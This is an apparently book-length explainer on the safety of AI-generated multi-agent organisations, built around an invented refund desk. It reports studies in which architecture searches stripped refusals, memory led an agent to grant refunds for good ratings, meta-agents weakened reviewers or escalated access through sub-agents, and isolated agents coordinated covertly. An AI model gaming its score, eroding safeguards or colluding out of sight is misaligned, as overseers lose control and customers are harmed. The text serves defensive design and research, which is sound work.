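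The same thing could happen on the refund desk if three reviewers each drafted a decision and a fourth agent picked the most complete one. In a test set of past requests labelled "pay" or "refuse", the answer "ask the owner" would never count as correct. A search would therefore favour designs that don't ask the owner, even about the $250 refund that the owner wanted to see.

The experiment covers one search with one model, which is now old and complied with most of the harmful requests even before the search. It shows that selection for performance can remove refusals, but not how often this happens. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe a possible mechanism in general terms: if selection leaves out relevant constraints, it can keep changes that were safe only under the test conditions. They do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

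Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the structure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that experience from harmless tasks made attacks more successful against all seven models they tested. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

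### Designs that do not dominate one another

The obvious remedy is to score safety as well as performance. The search must then compare designs that do better on one score and worse on the other. Suppose a meta-agent has designed four refund desks, and a test counts the honest requests each desk decides correctly and the manipulation attempts it resists.

| Design | Correct decisions (%) | Manipulation resisted (%) |
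|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 40 |
| B | 85 | 55 |
| C | 80 | 50 |
| D | 75 | 90 |

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. B dominates C, so the search can discard C. None of A, B and D dominates another, because the safer designs among them make fewer correct decisions. Designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto front, and somebody has to choose among them according to what matters most.

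Choosing by weighted average can rule out a reasonable design whatever the weights. Let w be the weight on correct decisions and 1 − w the weight on resistance to manipulation. B scores higher than A only if w is below 0.68, and higher than D only if w is above 0.78. No weight satisfies both conditions, so B never gets the highest score.

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, use a different rule to improve the scaffolds of coding agents. It looks at how far a design falls short of the best value seen for each score, here 92 and 90, and keeps the design with the smallest value of

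max( w × (92 − correct decisions), (1 − w) × (90 − manipulation resisted) ).

With w = 0.8, this gives 10 for A, 7 for B and 13.6 for D, so B wins. The system searches with several weights at once and keeps one design for each, which preserves designs with different strengths.

Two good averages can still hide a problem. Yu and colleagues count a program as functional if it passes its tests and as secure if known attacks on it fail. If f is the share of programs that are functional and s the share that are secure, the share that are both lies between

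max(0, f + s − 1) and min(f, s).

With f = 80% and s = 70%, the share of programs that are both could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so Yu and colleagues report that share too.

They found that better scaffolds often improved function and security together, but that optimising for function alone brought only marginal gains in security. *MOAE* (2026) adds the quality of the agent's intermediate steps as a third objective. It reports that the benchmark's official attacks no longer succeeded against agents using Qwen3, but a real attacker could try others.

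### AgentBreeder

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) selects whole groups of agents on two objectives. The search starts from the seven hand-made scaffolds that Hu and colleagues used for Meta Agent Search. In each of 20 generations, a meta-agent writes ten new scaffolds by changing an existing one or combining two. The system sorts all the scaffolds into clusters with similar names and code, finds the Pareto front of each cluster, and draws the next parents from these fronts, which keeps several kinds of design in the search.

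The meta-agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the scaffolds ran on GPT-4o mini, both of which are old models. Some changes came from a list of written safety suggestions, such as adding an agent that considers the ethical effects of a decision, or restricting each agent to its own responsibilities.

Rosser and Foerster ran separate searches for reading comprehension (DROP), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They measured safety with harmful questions from SALAD-Bench, in a version that adds tricks for getting past a model's refusals. A language model judged each response against principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The three searches and their tests cost about $600.

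The headline result is an average safety gain of 79.4%. This is a relative increase, and the paper doesn't name the design it compares against. The figure matches a comparison with the safest of the seven starting scaffolds, which has the model consider general principles before it answers. That scaffold resisted 40.8% of the harmful questions, while the three chosen designs resisted 73.2% on average, and

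73.2 / 40.8 − 1 ≈ 79.4%.

The next table compares each chosen design with that scaffold on unused questions. Helpfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Search | Capability: start → chosen | Safety: start → chosen | Helpfulness: start → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 71.4 → 62.0 | 40.8 → 86.0 | 85.2 → 83.6 |
| MMLU | 79.2 → 84.0 | 40.8 → 84.4 | 85.2 → 76.0 |
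| GPQA | 30.8 → 36.8 | 40.8 → 49.2 | 85.2 → 86.8 |

On DROP, capability fell by 9 points, although Rosser and Foerster write that capability was maintained or improved. Compared with the most capable starting scaffold, which scored 78.0%, it fell by 16 points. The same search also found a design that scored 79.0% for capability and 46.4% for safety. Neither design is better on both measures, and the headline figure depends on having chosen the safer one. The reported capability gain of up to 21.0% comes from a third design, found in the GPQA search, which scored only 57.6% for helpfulness.

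The baseline may also be too low, because one of the hand-made scaffolds scored 55.6% for safety in a separate experiment in the same paper. Against that score, the average gain would be about 32%, which is still substantial.

The GPQA search shows that a design can score well on safety by refusing to answer. Its safest design resisted 95.2% of the harmful questions, but its helpfulness was only 49.6% because it tended to apologise and refuse anything outside its field. One of the written suggestions, a fail-safe that returns a default output when it detects harm, may have encouraged this. Rosser and Foerster excluded such designs when they chose the best one. The design they chose was only 8 points safer than the starting scaffold, a difference that could be due to chance. A safety test needs to include honest requests too, because a refund desk that refuses every request would also resist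 all manipulation.

AgentBreeder also has an adversarial mode, which searches for unsafe scaffolds so that developers can find weaknesses before release.

When Rosser and Foerster ran the search for capability alone, safety did not collapse as it had with AFlow. The resulting designs had safety scores of 39.4% to 58.0%, compared with 17.8% to 55.6% for three hand-made scaffolds. Designs from Meta Agent Search, which also ignores safety, scored higher, at 57.0% to 76.4%. Rosser and Foerster conclude that leaving safety out of the objective has no strong effect on safety in either direction.

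The contrast with AFlow may come from the models, the safety tests or luck. A scaffold built to answer short exam questions may also reduce every response to a letter or a phrase, which cannot contain much harm. The comparison does not include helpfulness scores for these designs, which would help to settle this.

### Six models in three scaffolds

Search methods change many things at once, so it is hard to tell what a particular structure does. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, instead gave six models the same questions directly and through three fixed scaffolds. A person specified these scaffolds in advance and did not select them for performance, so the experiment tests structure and not selection. The scaffolds were:

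- ReAct, in which one agent alternates between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator
- a critic scaffold, in which a second agent comments on the first agent's answer, and the first may revise it once
- map-reduce, which splits the question into parts, has a worker answer each part without seeing the rest, and combines the answers

The questions tested four kinds of behaviour: social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench), and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 responses. The table gives the share of safe responses to direct questions and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

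| Model | Direct (%) | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| All models | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

(Gemini's scores leave out sycophancy, so they aren't comparable with the others.)

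Gringras treats a change of less than 2 points as practically no change. By that standard, ReAct and the critic made no difference on average, but map-reduce produced about one additional unsafe response for every 14 questions.

The critic scaffold is the closest of the three to a small organisation with a reviewer, and its average combines gains and losses. Truthfulness rose from 83.5% to 87.6%, and resistance to sycophancy rose by 2.1 points. Since the overall average still fell slightly and the refusal score barely moved, the BBQ score must have fallen by roughly 8 points. Each BBQ question comes with a short passage. In half of the cases, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the unbiased response is "unknown". The critic made models correctly choose "unknown" more often in these cases, so the loss probably comes from the other half, where the passage contains the answer and "unknown"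 is wrong. On the refund desk, a reviewer with the same tendency would ask customers for receipts they had already sent.

### A change in conduct or a change in the test

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, but the map-reduce step that splits up the question usually leaves out the answer options. In a sample of these runs, at most 5 of the 125 to 150 prompts at any worker position contained markers for the options. The workers therefore answer it as an open question, and the last step, which does see the options, has to match their answers to one of them.

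Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both forms to find out how much the format matters. The results combine direct answers with answers from another scaffold, in which three workers each see the whole question.

| Questions | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 |

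The models seem much less sycophantic on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. But a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the scoring. It would be a mistake to attribute a difference between two organisations to their structure if one was tested with multiple-choice questions and the other with open-ended ones.

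When the format was held constant, the scaffold whose workers see the whole question did almost as well as direct answering, so having several agents did not by itself make the answers less safe. Both gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100 in multiple-choice form. In open-ended form, the scaffold gave 837 and direct answering gave 843.

Scores probably fell under map-reduce because information gets lost when the scaffold splits up the question and recombines the partial answers. The change of format alone doesn't explain the drop. Open-ended questions got higher scores on both BBQ and TruthfulQA, so if map-reduce had only made the questions open-ended, its scores on both should have risen. Instead they fell, by 19 points on TruthfulQA. The drop is little evidence of the models' values, but it is still a fault in the organisation, because a user would receive the wrong answer whatever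 the cause.

Sycophancy is harder to explain. On the same questions, map-reduce made Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8 points and Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8. Both models lost the options in the same way, so the scaffold's effect must depend on the model. The average change across all models was only 0.4 points, so reporting the average alone would hide these differences.

Scoring rules can mislead in the same way. Gringras found that a simple program that looks for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

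Gringras discloses a possible conflict of interest. Opus 4.6 built much of the test software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding its results lowers the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

### How many cases a safety test needs

An organisation's structure can evidently make it more or less safe, and which of these happens can depend on the model. An owner who replaces the model in a working organisation should therefore repeat the safety test, even if no role or link has changed.

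The size of the test depends on the size of the change it has to detect. Suppose the organisation responds safely with probability p₁ before the change and p₂ after it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

test cases. A fall from 36.3% to 5.6%, as in the AFlow experiment, needs only about 24 cases. A fall from 90% to 88% needs more than 3,800. The shop owner could write two dozen manipulative e-mails in an afternoon and would probably notice a collapse, but a small decline would go undetected.

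The owner's test should also check what the agents do. RedCode-Gen consists of requests for code, and the safety scores of Rosser and Foerster and of Gringras come from written answers to questions. None of these tests includes an agent that has a payment key and could send money while its final message looks harmless. Yang and Shi's count of wrongful database changes is closer to what the owner needs. For the refund desk, the best measure is the payment record in a test account. The meta-agent should not be able to edit the test or that record.

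## What the designing agent should not be able to change

A meta-agent should be unable to edit some parts of the design, as well as the test account and its payment record. On the refund desk, the reviewer is a page of instructions, the payer's permissions are a list of tools, and the rule that sends large refunds to the owner is one sentence. An agent that can rewrite the whole design can rewrite all of these.

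### Safeguards inside the design

The risk follows from three premises:

1. Reviewers, permissions and stopping rules are parts of the design that the meta-agent can change.
2. The meta-agent keeps changes that raise its score.
3. Safeguards cost time and money and sometimes block work that would have counted as a success, while the harm they prevent rarely affects the score.

If all three hold, some changes will raise the score because they weaken a safeguard, and a long enough search will probably find one and keep it. Suppose a meta-agent tries one change per round, 1 change in 20 weakens a safeguard, and half of those raise the score. The chance that it keeps at least one of them in 30 rounds is

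1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)³⁰ ≈ 53%.

The meta-agent could remove a check unintentionally. The most obvious way is to delete the reviewer, but it could also raise the limit from $200 to $500, have the reviewer read a summary instead of the customer's e-mail, or treat a request as approved if the owner doesn't answer within an hour. Each of these last three changes would make the desk faster without changing a diagram of its agents and links.

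Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, analyse the extreme case, in which a system can also change the procedure by which it changes. (Ruixiao Lin, the first author, is not the Lin of *From Agents to Edges* or of *Skill-MAS*.) They write the design at step t as

Wₜ = (Gₜ, Πₜ, Ωₜ, Aₜ),

where G is the workflow graph, Π the rules for passing data between its parts, Ω the objectives and the limits on permitted changes, and A the procedure that makes the changes. The next version is

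Wₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(Wₜ, φₜ, rₜ),

where φ is the score and r the raw feedback behind it. The procedure A produces the next version and is also part of what it rewrites. Lin and colleagues call this "optimizer-optimizee collapse", because nothing separates the optimiser from the system it optimises any more. A rule such as "never remove the reviewer" gives no lasting protection if it is stored in Ω and A can edit Ω.

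Few of the systems described above go this far. Lin and colleagues' main example is Gödel Agent, which can rewrite the routine it uses to rewrite itself. In AFlow and Meta Agent Search, people control the outer loop. AFlow cannot replace its evaluator or give itself more than 20 rounds, although it can weaken a reviewer inside the workflow it is improving. Lin and colleagues therefore expect a milder version of the problem in such systems.

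The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two decades ago, could rewrite any part of itself, but only after formally proving that the change was justified. Current systems rely on a test score instead of a proof, and the score can miss whatever the test doesn't cover.

Lin and colleagues base this part of their work on analysis rather than measurement, and they sometimes write as if the loss of safeguards were certain. The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Critics became more common during the training of MetaAgent-X, but the AFlow search removed most refusals. An owner can avoid the problem by moving the safeguards to a place the meta-agent cannot edit, which makes the first premise false.

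### Access that grows as agents create agents

An agent that can create others can extend its own reach through them. If the intake agent can create a helper and choose its tools, there is little point in withholding the payment tool from the intake agent. The usual remedy is a rule that a new agent gets at most what its creator has:

permissions of the new agent ⊆ permissions of its creator.

This rule doesn't limit total spending. Suppose the payer can send up to $200 a day and create three helpers with the same allowance, each of which can create three more, down to the fourth level below the payer. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents, which together can send $24,200 a day while each stays within its own limit. To prevent this, whatever a helper spends must also count against its creator's allowance.

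Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Lin and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends e-mail, which together allow an agent to send private data to outsiders. Similarly, a manager that holds every tool so that it can hand them out could create a helper that both approves and pays refunds. The helper would have no more access than the manager, but it would break the separation of duties. The software therefore needs a further rule that no agent, including the manager, may hold both powers.

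### Reviewers who depend on the agents they review

The CEO agent may weaken or replace a strict reviewer to clear the queue of refunds if it has the power to rewrite the reviewer's instructions, cut its budget or replace it. Language models can also give in when no other agent has this power over them, as Project Vend's chief executive did when the shopkeeper asked for leniency.

A reviewer can also depend on another agent for information. If the intake agent summarises each e-mail as "valid request, receipt attached", a reviewer that sees only the summary has little basis for disagreeing. The reviewer needs access to the original e-mail and the order record.

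A program can check for the first kind of dependence. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can create, instruct, fund or dismiss the second, then checks that no path of arrows leads from an agent to its own reviewer. In a company like Paperclip's, where everyone ultimately reports to the CEO, paths lead from the CEO to every other agent if managers have these powers over their subordinates. No agent in the company can then review the CEO independently, so the owner or something outside the company has to do it. The same is true of a meta-agent that writes all the roles, because it also writes every reviewer's instructions.

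### One model in every role

An owner who worries about missed faults might add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same faults, the pair still misses 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share of faults that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

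where m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%.

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all use the same model and it has a blind spot. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of all faults, 8% because the model never recognises them and 2% by chance. Whether there are two reviewers or ten, together they still miss about 8%.

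A generated organisation is especially prone to this because the same model may also have designed it. If the meta-agent applies the $200 limit to each refund separately, a reviewer running on the same model will probably do the same and approve two $150 refunds on one order. Using another company's model for the review may help, although models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. A short program that adds up the refunds on each order would be more reliable here than a review by any model.

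Agents that look independent in the design may also influence each other. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had coordinated through a channel that nobody designed. An owner can look for such channels by comparing the links in the design with a log of which agents read and wrote the same files.

### Reorganisation faster than people can follow

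A meta-agent can revise an organisation faster than its owner can read the revisions. If it made 40 changes a day and each took 15 minutes to read, the owner would spend ten hours a day reading. Most owners would soon approve changes without reading them, or read only the differences from the previous version.

Someone who reads only the latest changes can miss a slow decline. Suppose the reviewer starts by checking every refund, and each revision cuts the share checked by a tenth, always for a sensible reason. After ten revisions the reviewer checks only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of refunds. Lin and colleagues point out that comparing each version with the one before may reveal nothing, while a comparison across ten versions may show that no recognisable safeguard remains. They also note that a safety certificate covers only the version that was tested. It is better to compare each new version with the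 last one that a person read in full.

Exceptions can also turn into rules. Chen and colleagues describe how information can gain authority in steps, from an observation to evidence, then to an instruction, a workflow policy and finally the authority to use a tool. For example, the owner might approve a $250 refund for a loyal customer. An agent notes that the owner trusts loyal customers, and a later revision lets the payer send such customers up to $250 without asking. Chen and colleagues argue that a change's success in one case does not authorise its wider use. Deleting the new rule may not be enough, because other agents may have copied it into their own notes. In the research they reviewed, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair the later effects of a bad change.

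### Fluid Structure, Rigid Record

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes a way to reduce these risks while keeping organisations flexible. The organisation assembles a new team for each task, but its records and division of powers stay the same. The design relies on a distinction between permission and privilege. Permission covers what an agent can read, which tools and channels it can use, and where it can write. Privilege covers the changes its decisions can cause in the organisation, such as approving work, creating agents, granting access or stopping a task.

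The design has four layers:

- **Persistent layer**: the permanent records and a pool of reusable specialists, which have no access to anything important until a task needs them.
- **Coordination layer**: the permissions and privileges that each agent holds at the moment.
- **Runtime layer**: the temporary team, its workspace, and a program called the Workflow Protocol that assembles the team and gives it its tasks.
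- **Human layer**: a control panel for the owner, and an agent that translates the owner's wishes into task descriptions but cannot approve its own translations.

Agents receive permissions and privileges through leases. A lease specifies the agent, the task, the permissions, the privileges, a budget, start and expiry times, and a way to revoke it. On the refund desk, the payer might get a lease to send $80 for one order within the next ten minutes and have no access to the payment tool at other times. Agents can create helpers, but only with narrower access than their own.

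An agent can propose an action, but ordinary software decides whether it takes effect. The software accepts an action only if

correct format AND active lease AND authorised by that lease AND preconditions met.

A precondition could be that nobody has refunded this order yet, which would stop a retry from paying the customer twice. The software then adds the action to a log that no agent can edit or delete. If the team's workspace is lost, the software can reconstruct the state of the work from the log, as long as the documents the log refers to still exist.

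Every agent belongs to one of three groups, whatever its speciality.

| Group | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | The material for its own task | Its temporary workspace |
| Review | The case that awaits a decision | Approvals, leases, workflows and stored results, within that case |
| Supervision | Samples from all the records | Very little, but it can flag a problem or halt a task |

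A reviewer cannot open a case on its own initiative, and a supervisor cannot approve the alternative it prefers. Only the owner can stop the whole organisation, by revoking all leases at once. The control panel keeps its own list of active leases, so this works even if the main records are down.

The next table separates what can vary from what stays fixed.

| Can change from task to task | Stays fixed |
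|---|---|
| The specialists and their temporary helpers | The separation of operation, review and supervision |
| Whether they work in a chain, in parallel or under a coordinator | The format of the records and who may write them |
| Tools, documents and leases | The history of accepted actions |
| The order of the work | The owner's power to correct and stop it |

This is a careful answer to the problem of editable safeguards, but three parts of it are weaker than they look. Revoking the leases is guaranteed to stop the agents only if every important action passes through the software, an assumption Zhu states. A payment agent that runs in an outside tool and keeps the payment key in a file, as a Paperclip agent might, could pay without a lease.

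It is also unclear how the Workflow Protocol chooses a team. Zhu insists that it is a program, not an agent, yet its choice has to depend on the task's uncertainty and risk and on a given team's chance of success. That chance is hard to predict, as the errors of Kim and colleagues' formula showed. If a language model supplies the estimates, it can reduce the review a task gets by rating the task as low-risk.

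Zhu's rules for major changes are inconsistent. In one place, Zhu writes that the human holds one of the two keys needed to approve them, but in another, the second key can come from a different reviewer or an automatic check. Two agents could therefore approve a major change without the human, and if both run on the same model, they may well miss the same faults. An owner who adopts the design should require a person's approval for any change to the fixed parts.

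Zhu offers little evidence that the organisation works. Small tests helped to refine a prototype, but Zhu reports no results from them and claims no advantage over other systems. Zhu plans to compare the full design with a single agent, a fixed workflow and a system like OneManCompany, and then to remove the design's features one at a time. Zhu also predicts that separating the three groups will catch more faults when the stakes are high, but on routine work may cost more than it saves.

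Zhu also proposes several measures that an owner could use with other designs. One is the share of important changes that have a valid lease and evidence in the log. If 392 of 400 refunds have both, the share is 98%, and the other eight need an explanation. The owner should take the total from the payment service, because a refund that bypassed the software wouldn't be in the log.

### Can fixed rules allow good redesigns?

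Fixed rules can prevent useful changes. Suppose a reviewer has checked 2,000 refunds of under $10, at a cost of 5 cents each or $100 in total, and found no faults. The true fault rate is then probably below 3/2,000, or 0.15%, so skipping the checks on the next 2,000 would save $100 and probably let through at most about three bad refunds, worth less than $30. A meta-agent would have a good case for proposing to stop checking small refunds.

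However, customers might learn that the shop pays small refunds automatically, and false claims could become more common. The old data cannot show this, so a person should make the decision. The meta-agent can still collect the evidence and write the proposal. The rule can then change, but the meta-agent cannot change who must approve it. Zhu likewise lets agents suggest policy changes but requires a reviewed decision to adopt them. This causes some delay and leaves the owner some work, which is acceptable if the list of protected rules is short. The objection is stronger against Zhu's three fixed groups, since many routine tasks may need only one agent.

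A capable designer might also improve the safeguards. It could notice that two refunds of $150 get around the $200 limit, and close the gap before the owner sees it. AgentBreeder found safer designs when safety was part of the score. A complete ban on editing safeguards would prevent or at least delay such improvements.

A compromise is to accept changes automatically if they only tighten the limits. Let Allowed(D) be everything that the worker agents can do without a person's approval under design D. The software accepts a new design without asking if

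Allowed(new) ⊆ Allowed(old),

and sends any other design to the owner. Under this rule, the meta-agent could close the $150 gap immediately but could not raise the $200 limit. Lin and colleagues cite research that points in a similar direction, according to which agents can quietly gain privileges through a series of small steps unless a fixed mechanism narrows what they may do.

The rule has to exclude reviewers and supervisors, because taking away a supervisor's access to the payment record reduces what an agent can do but makes the organisation less safe. The rule also doesn't help with some changes to a worker's instructions, because nobody can list everything that a page of English allows. Tighter limits can also block honest customers, so the owner still needs to test the new design on honest requests.

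A more capable meta-agent is worth asking for more proposals, but they still need approval. It is also better at finding changes that raise the score by weakening a check, and nobody can tell these from real improvements by the score alone. The Gödel machine would have required a proof that a change was an improvement, which nobody can supply for a role written in English.

### What official guidance covers

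Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), directly addresses agents that create other agents. It notes that current systems for checking identity typically assume a single person, and have difficulty when agents create several sub-agents or when one agent acts for several people with different permissions. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied if necessary to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and that organisations record every delegation of authority. An owner who ties a sub-agent only to another agent should make sure that the chain of agents ends at a person.

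IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Its advice on identity has no matching rule for an agent that gives permissions to another agent, even though access can multiply this way.

IMDA says that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain responsible for what the agents do. It suggests that senior managers set the permitted uses and the limits on data, product teams design the agents, and security staff define the basic safeguards. This division of duties doesn't cover a meta-agent, which takes over part of the product team's job.

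IMDA also recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, with short, clear requests and regular audits of whether the approvals still work. Its other examples of when to require approval are high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour. It does not list changes to the organisation itself, such as a new role or a weaker rule, but owners can add these to their own list. These details are from the January version, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May.

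In the same month, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The guidance treats privilege, structure and accountability as separate kinds of risk. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, named privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the dangers when it announced the guidance. According to TechInformed, some of the systems the guidance covers can create sub-agents without continuous human involvement.

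The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents in February. Zhu cites it for four requirements: identity, authorisation, auditing and non-repudiation (nobody can later deny having taken an action). Meeting these requirements would help an owner trace a wrong payment to the agent that made it, but wouldn't settle whether a meta-agent may rewrite the reviewer. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties on the people and organisations that provide or deploy AI systems, and has no rules specifically for agents that design other agents.

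None of this lets an owner pass responsibility to a meta-agent. Under IMDA's framework, the shop remains accountable if the payer sends money to the wrong customer, even if a meta-agent created the payer and no person read its instructions. The shop should therefore keep a copy of every version of the organisation, with the name of the person who approved it and a record of what that person saw.

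## Checking a generated organisation: a worked example

An owner who remains responsible for a generated organisation needs a way to check it before the agents start work. The refund desk in this example is invented. It is larger than the earlier one and has a new specification. The desk should decide the refund requests that customers send by e-mail and pay the valid ones, within these limits:

- at most $500 per refund and $2,000 a day
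- at most $100 a month for running the agents
- no payment without the approval of the owner or an independent agent
- no powers beyond reading e-mails and orders, writing to customers, assigning tasks, and proposing, approving and paying refunds

The meta-agent proposes five agents:

| Agent | Reports to | Powers | Monthly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Owner | Assign tasks | $30 |
| Intake agent | Manager | Read e-mails and orders, write to customers | $20 |
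| Adjudicator | Manager | Read e-mails and orders, propose refunds | $40 |
| Auditor | Adjudicator | Read e-mails and orders, approve refunds | $25 |
| Payer | Manager | Pay refunds within the two limits, create agents | $15 |

Every agent can rewrite the instructions of the agents that report to it. A request moves through the desk like this:

```
message → intake agent → adjudicator
adjudicator → refusal        if the request is not valid
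adjudicator → auditor        if it proposes a refund
auditor → payer → payment    if the auditor approves
auditor → adjudicator        if the auditor rejects the proposal
```

The candidate has four deliberate faults. The auditor reports to the agent whose work it checks, the payer can create agents, the budgets add up to $130, and the adjudicator can redo rejected proposals without limit. A short program can find all four with five checks. It should run them in order, because the later checks depend on the design having passed the earlier ones.

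### Format and references

The program first confirms that every required field is present and that every name refers to something that exists. The design would fail this check if the auditor reported to a misspelled "adjudcator", or if an approved refund went to a "payment agent" missing from the design. The program can also compare the input each agent expects with what other agents send it, as with the contracts in *Meta-Agent*. The candidate design passes these checks.

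The software that runs the agents may not catch such mistakes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 135 faulty workflows from bug reports, each paired with its corrected version. All 135 passed the built-in checks of the frameworks they were written for. (Yanju Chen, the first author, is not the Chen of *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*.)

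APSIS translates a workflow into a graph and compares it with a list of fault patterns, without running any agent. In its developers' own test, it flagged 84% of the faulty workflows and 8% of the corrected ones. Three language models given the same job flagged 77% to 88% of the faulty workflows, but also 49% to 67% of the corrected ones. The lower rate of false alarms is a good reason to use a program for these checks instead of a language model.

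An owner should still expect false alarms. Half of the workflows in the test were faulty. If only one design in ten were faulty, then with the same error rates

(0.1 × 0.84) / (0.1 × 0.84 + 0.9 × 0.08) ≈ 54%

of the flagged designs would really be faulty. The list of patterns also came from 31 reports in the same collection as the test cases, which may have flattered the results. The best evidence for APSIS is that it found 36 unknown faults in other projects, all of which the maintainers confirmed or fixed.

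### One root, no cycles and a reachable end

Next, the program follows the reporting lines upwards from every agent. All five lead to the owner and none loops, so the reporting tree has one root. The auditor's line passes this check even though it goes through the wrong manager.

To check the workflow, the program searches forwards from the customer's message and backwards from the two possible ends, payment and refusal. A step that only the forward search reaches is a trap, because a case can get there but cannot finish. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and prints the path to the trap. In one of its examples, a developer forgot to connect the step that drafts replies to the step that sends them, so normal-priority e-mails stopped at the drafting step without any error message.

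The candidate has no traps, because a case can always leave the review loop through an approval or a refusal. But the case can also stay in the loop indefinitely if the auditor keeps rejecting the same proposal and the adjudicator keeps redoing it. The check therefore also needs a rule that every loop has a fixed limit on repetitions, which the candidate fails because its review loop has no limit.

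Endless loops can be expensive. Yanju Chen and colleagues cite a run that cost $47,000 when it should have cost less than $50. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 code repositories for loops without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. Those projects are fewer than 1% of the repositories, but nobody knows how many such loops the tool missed.

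Hou and colleagues stress that a limit must cover the path that repeats. A cap of 20 tool calls per run would not help the refund desk, because each rejection starts a new run of the adjudicator. APSIS found one project where the program could never reach its step limit, and another where the failure counter kept resetting. The owner can repair the refund desk by having the software count the attempts at each request and send the case to the owner after three.

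### Access within the creator's and the specification's

The third check applies the rule that an agent gets at most what its creator has, and also compares each agent with the specification:

powers of the agent ⊆ powers in the specification.

The owner counts as the creator of these five agents, because the meta-agent only writes the design and the owner puts it into effect. The first condition will matter if the five agents create others. The payer fails the second condition because it can create agents, a power that isn't in the specification. Removing that power fixes the problem.

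This is the principle of least privilege. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a widely used catalogue of safeguards. In control AC-6, NIST tells organisations to allow only the access that assigned tasks require. The control also covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes agents well, and notes that an organisation may have to create additional roles to comply. A single agent could perhaps do all five agents' work more cheaply, but it would need all their powers.

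*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to every tool, whether or not the task requires it, and that the user who writes the request may know little about security. The specification is therefore safer if it lists what the agents may do rather than what they may not. If the owner forgets to include a permission, the desk will stop and ask for it, but a forgotten prohibition might go unnoticed.

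A tool's name is too vague to compare with the specification. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) attaches a purpose, a recipient and an expiry time to each permission, and a sub-agent's permission may not be wider than its parent's in any of these. On the refund desk, a program can compare the permission "send up to $500 to the customer who placed the order, today" with the specification. In *L3M* (2026), an agent can grant access to agents it creates but never to itself.

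The declared powers must also match what the tools can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three coding assistants and 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project. OpenCode's planning mode restricts ordinary file editing, but the agent still had a terminal, so it could bring about the same 537 outcomes as in building mode. If the intake agent had a terminal, the table of powers would likewise understate what it could do.

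### Separation of duties as a graph test

In control AC-5, NIST recommends dividing functions among different people or roles, so that nobody can abuse their access alone. On the refund desk, every path from a customer's message to a payment must pass through an approver that neither the requester nor the payer controls. The adjudicator proposes the refund, so it is the requester. An agent controls every agent below it in the management tree.

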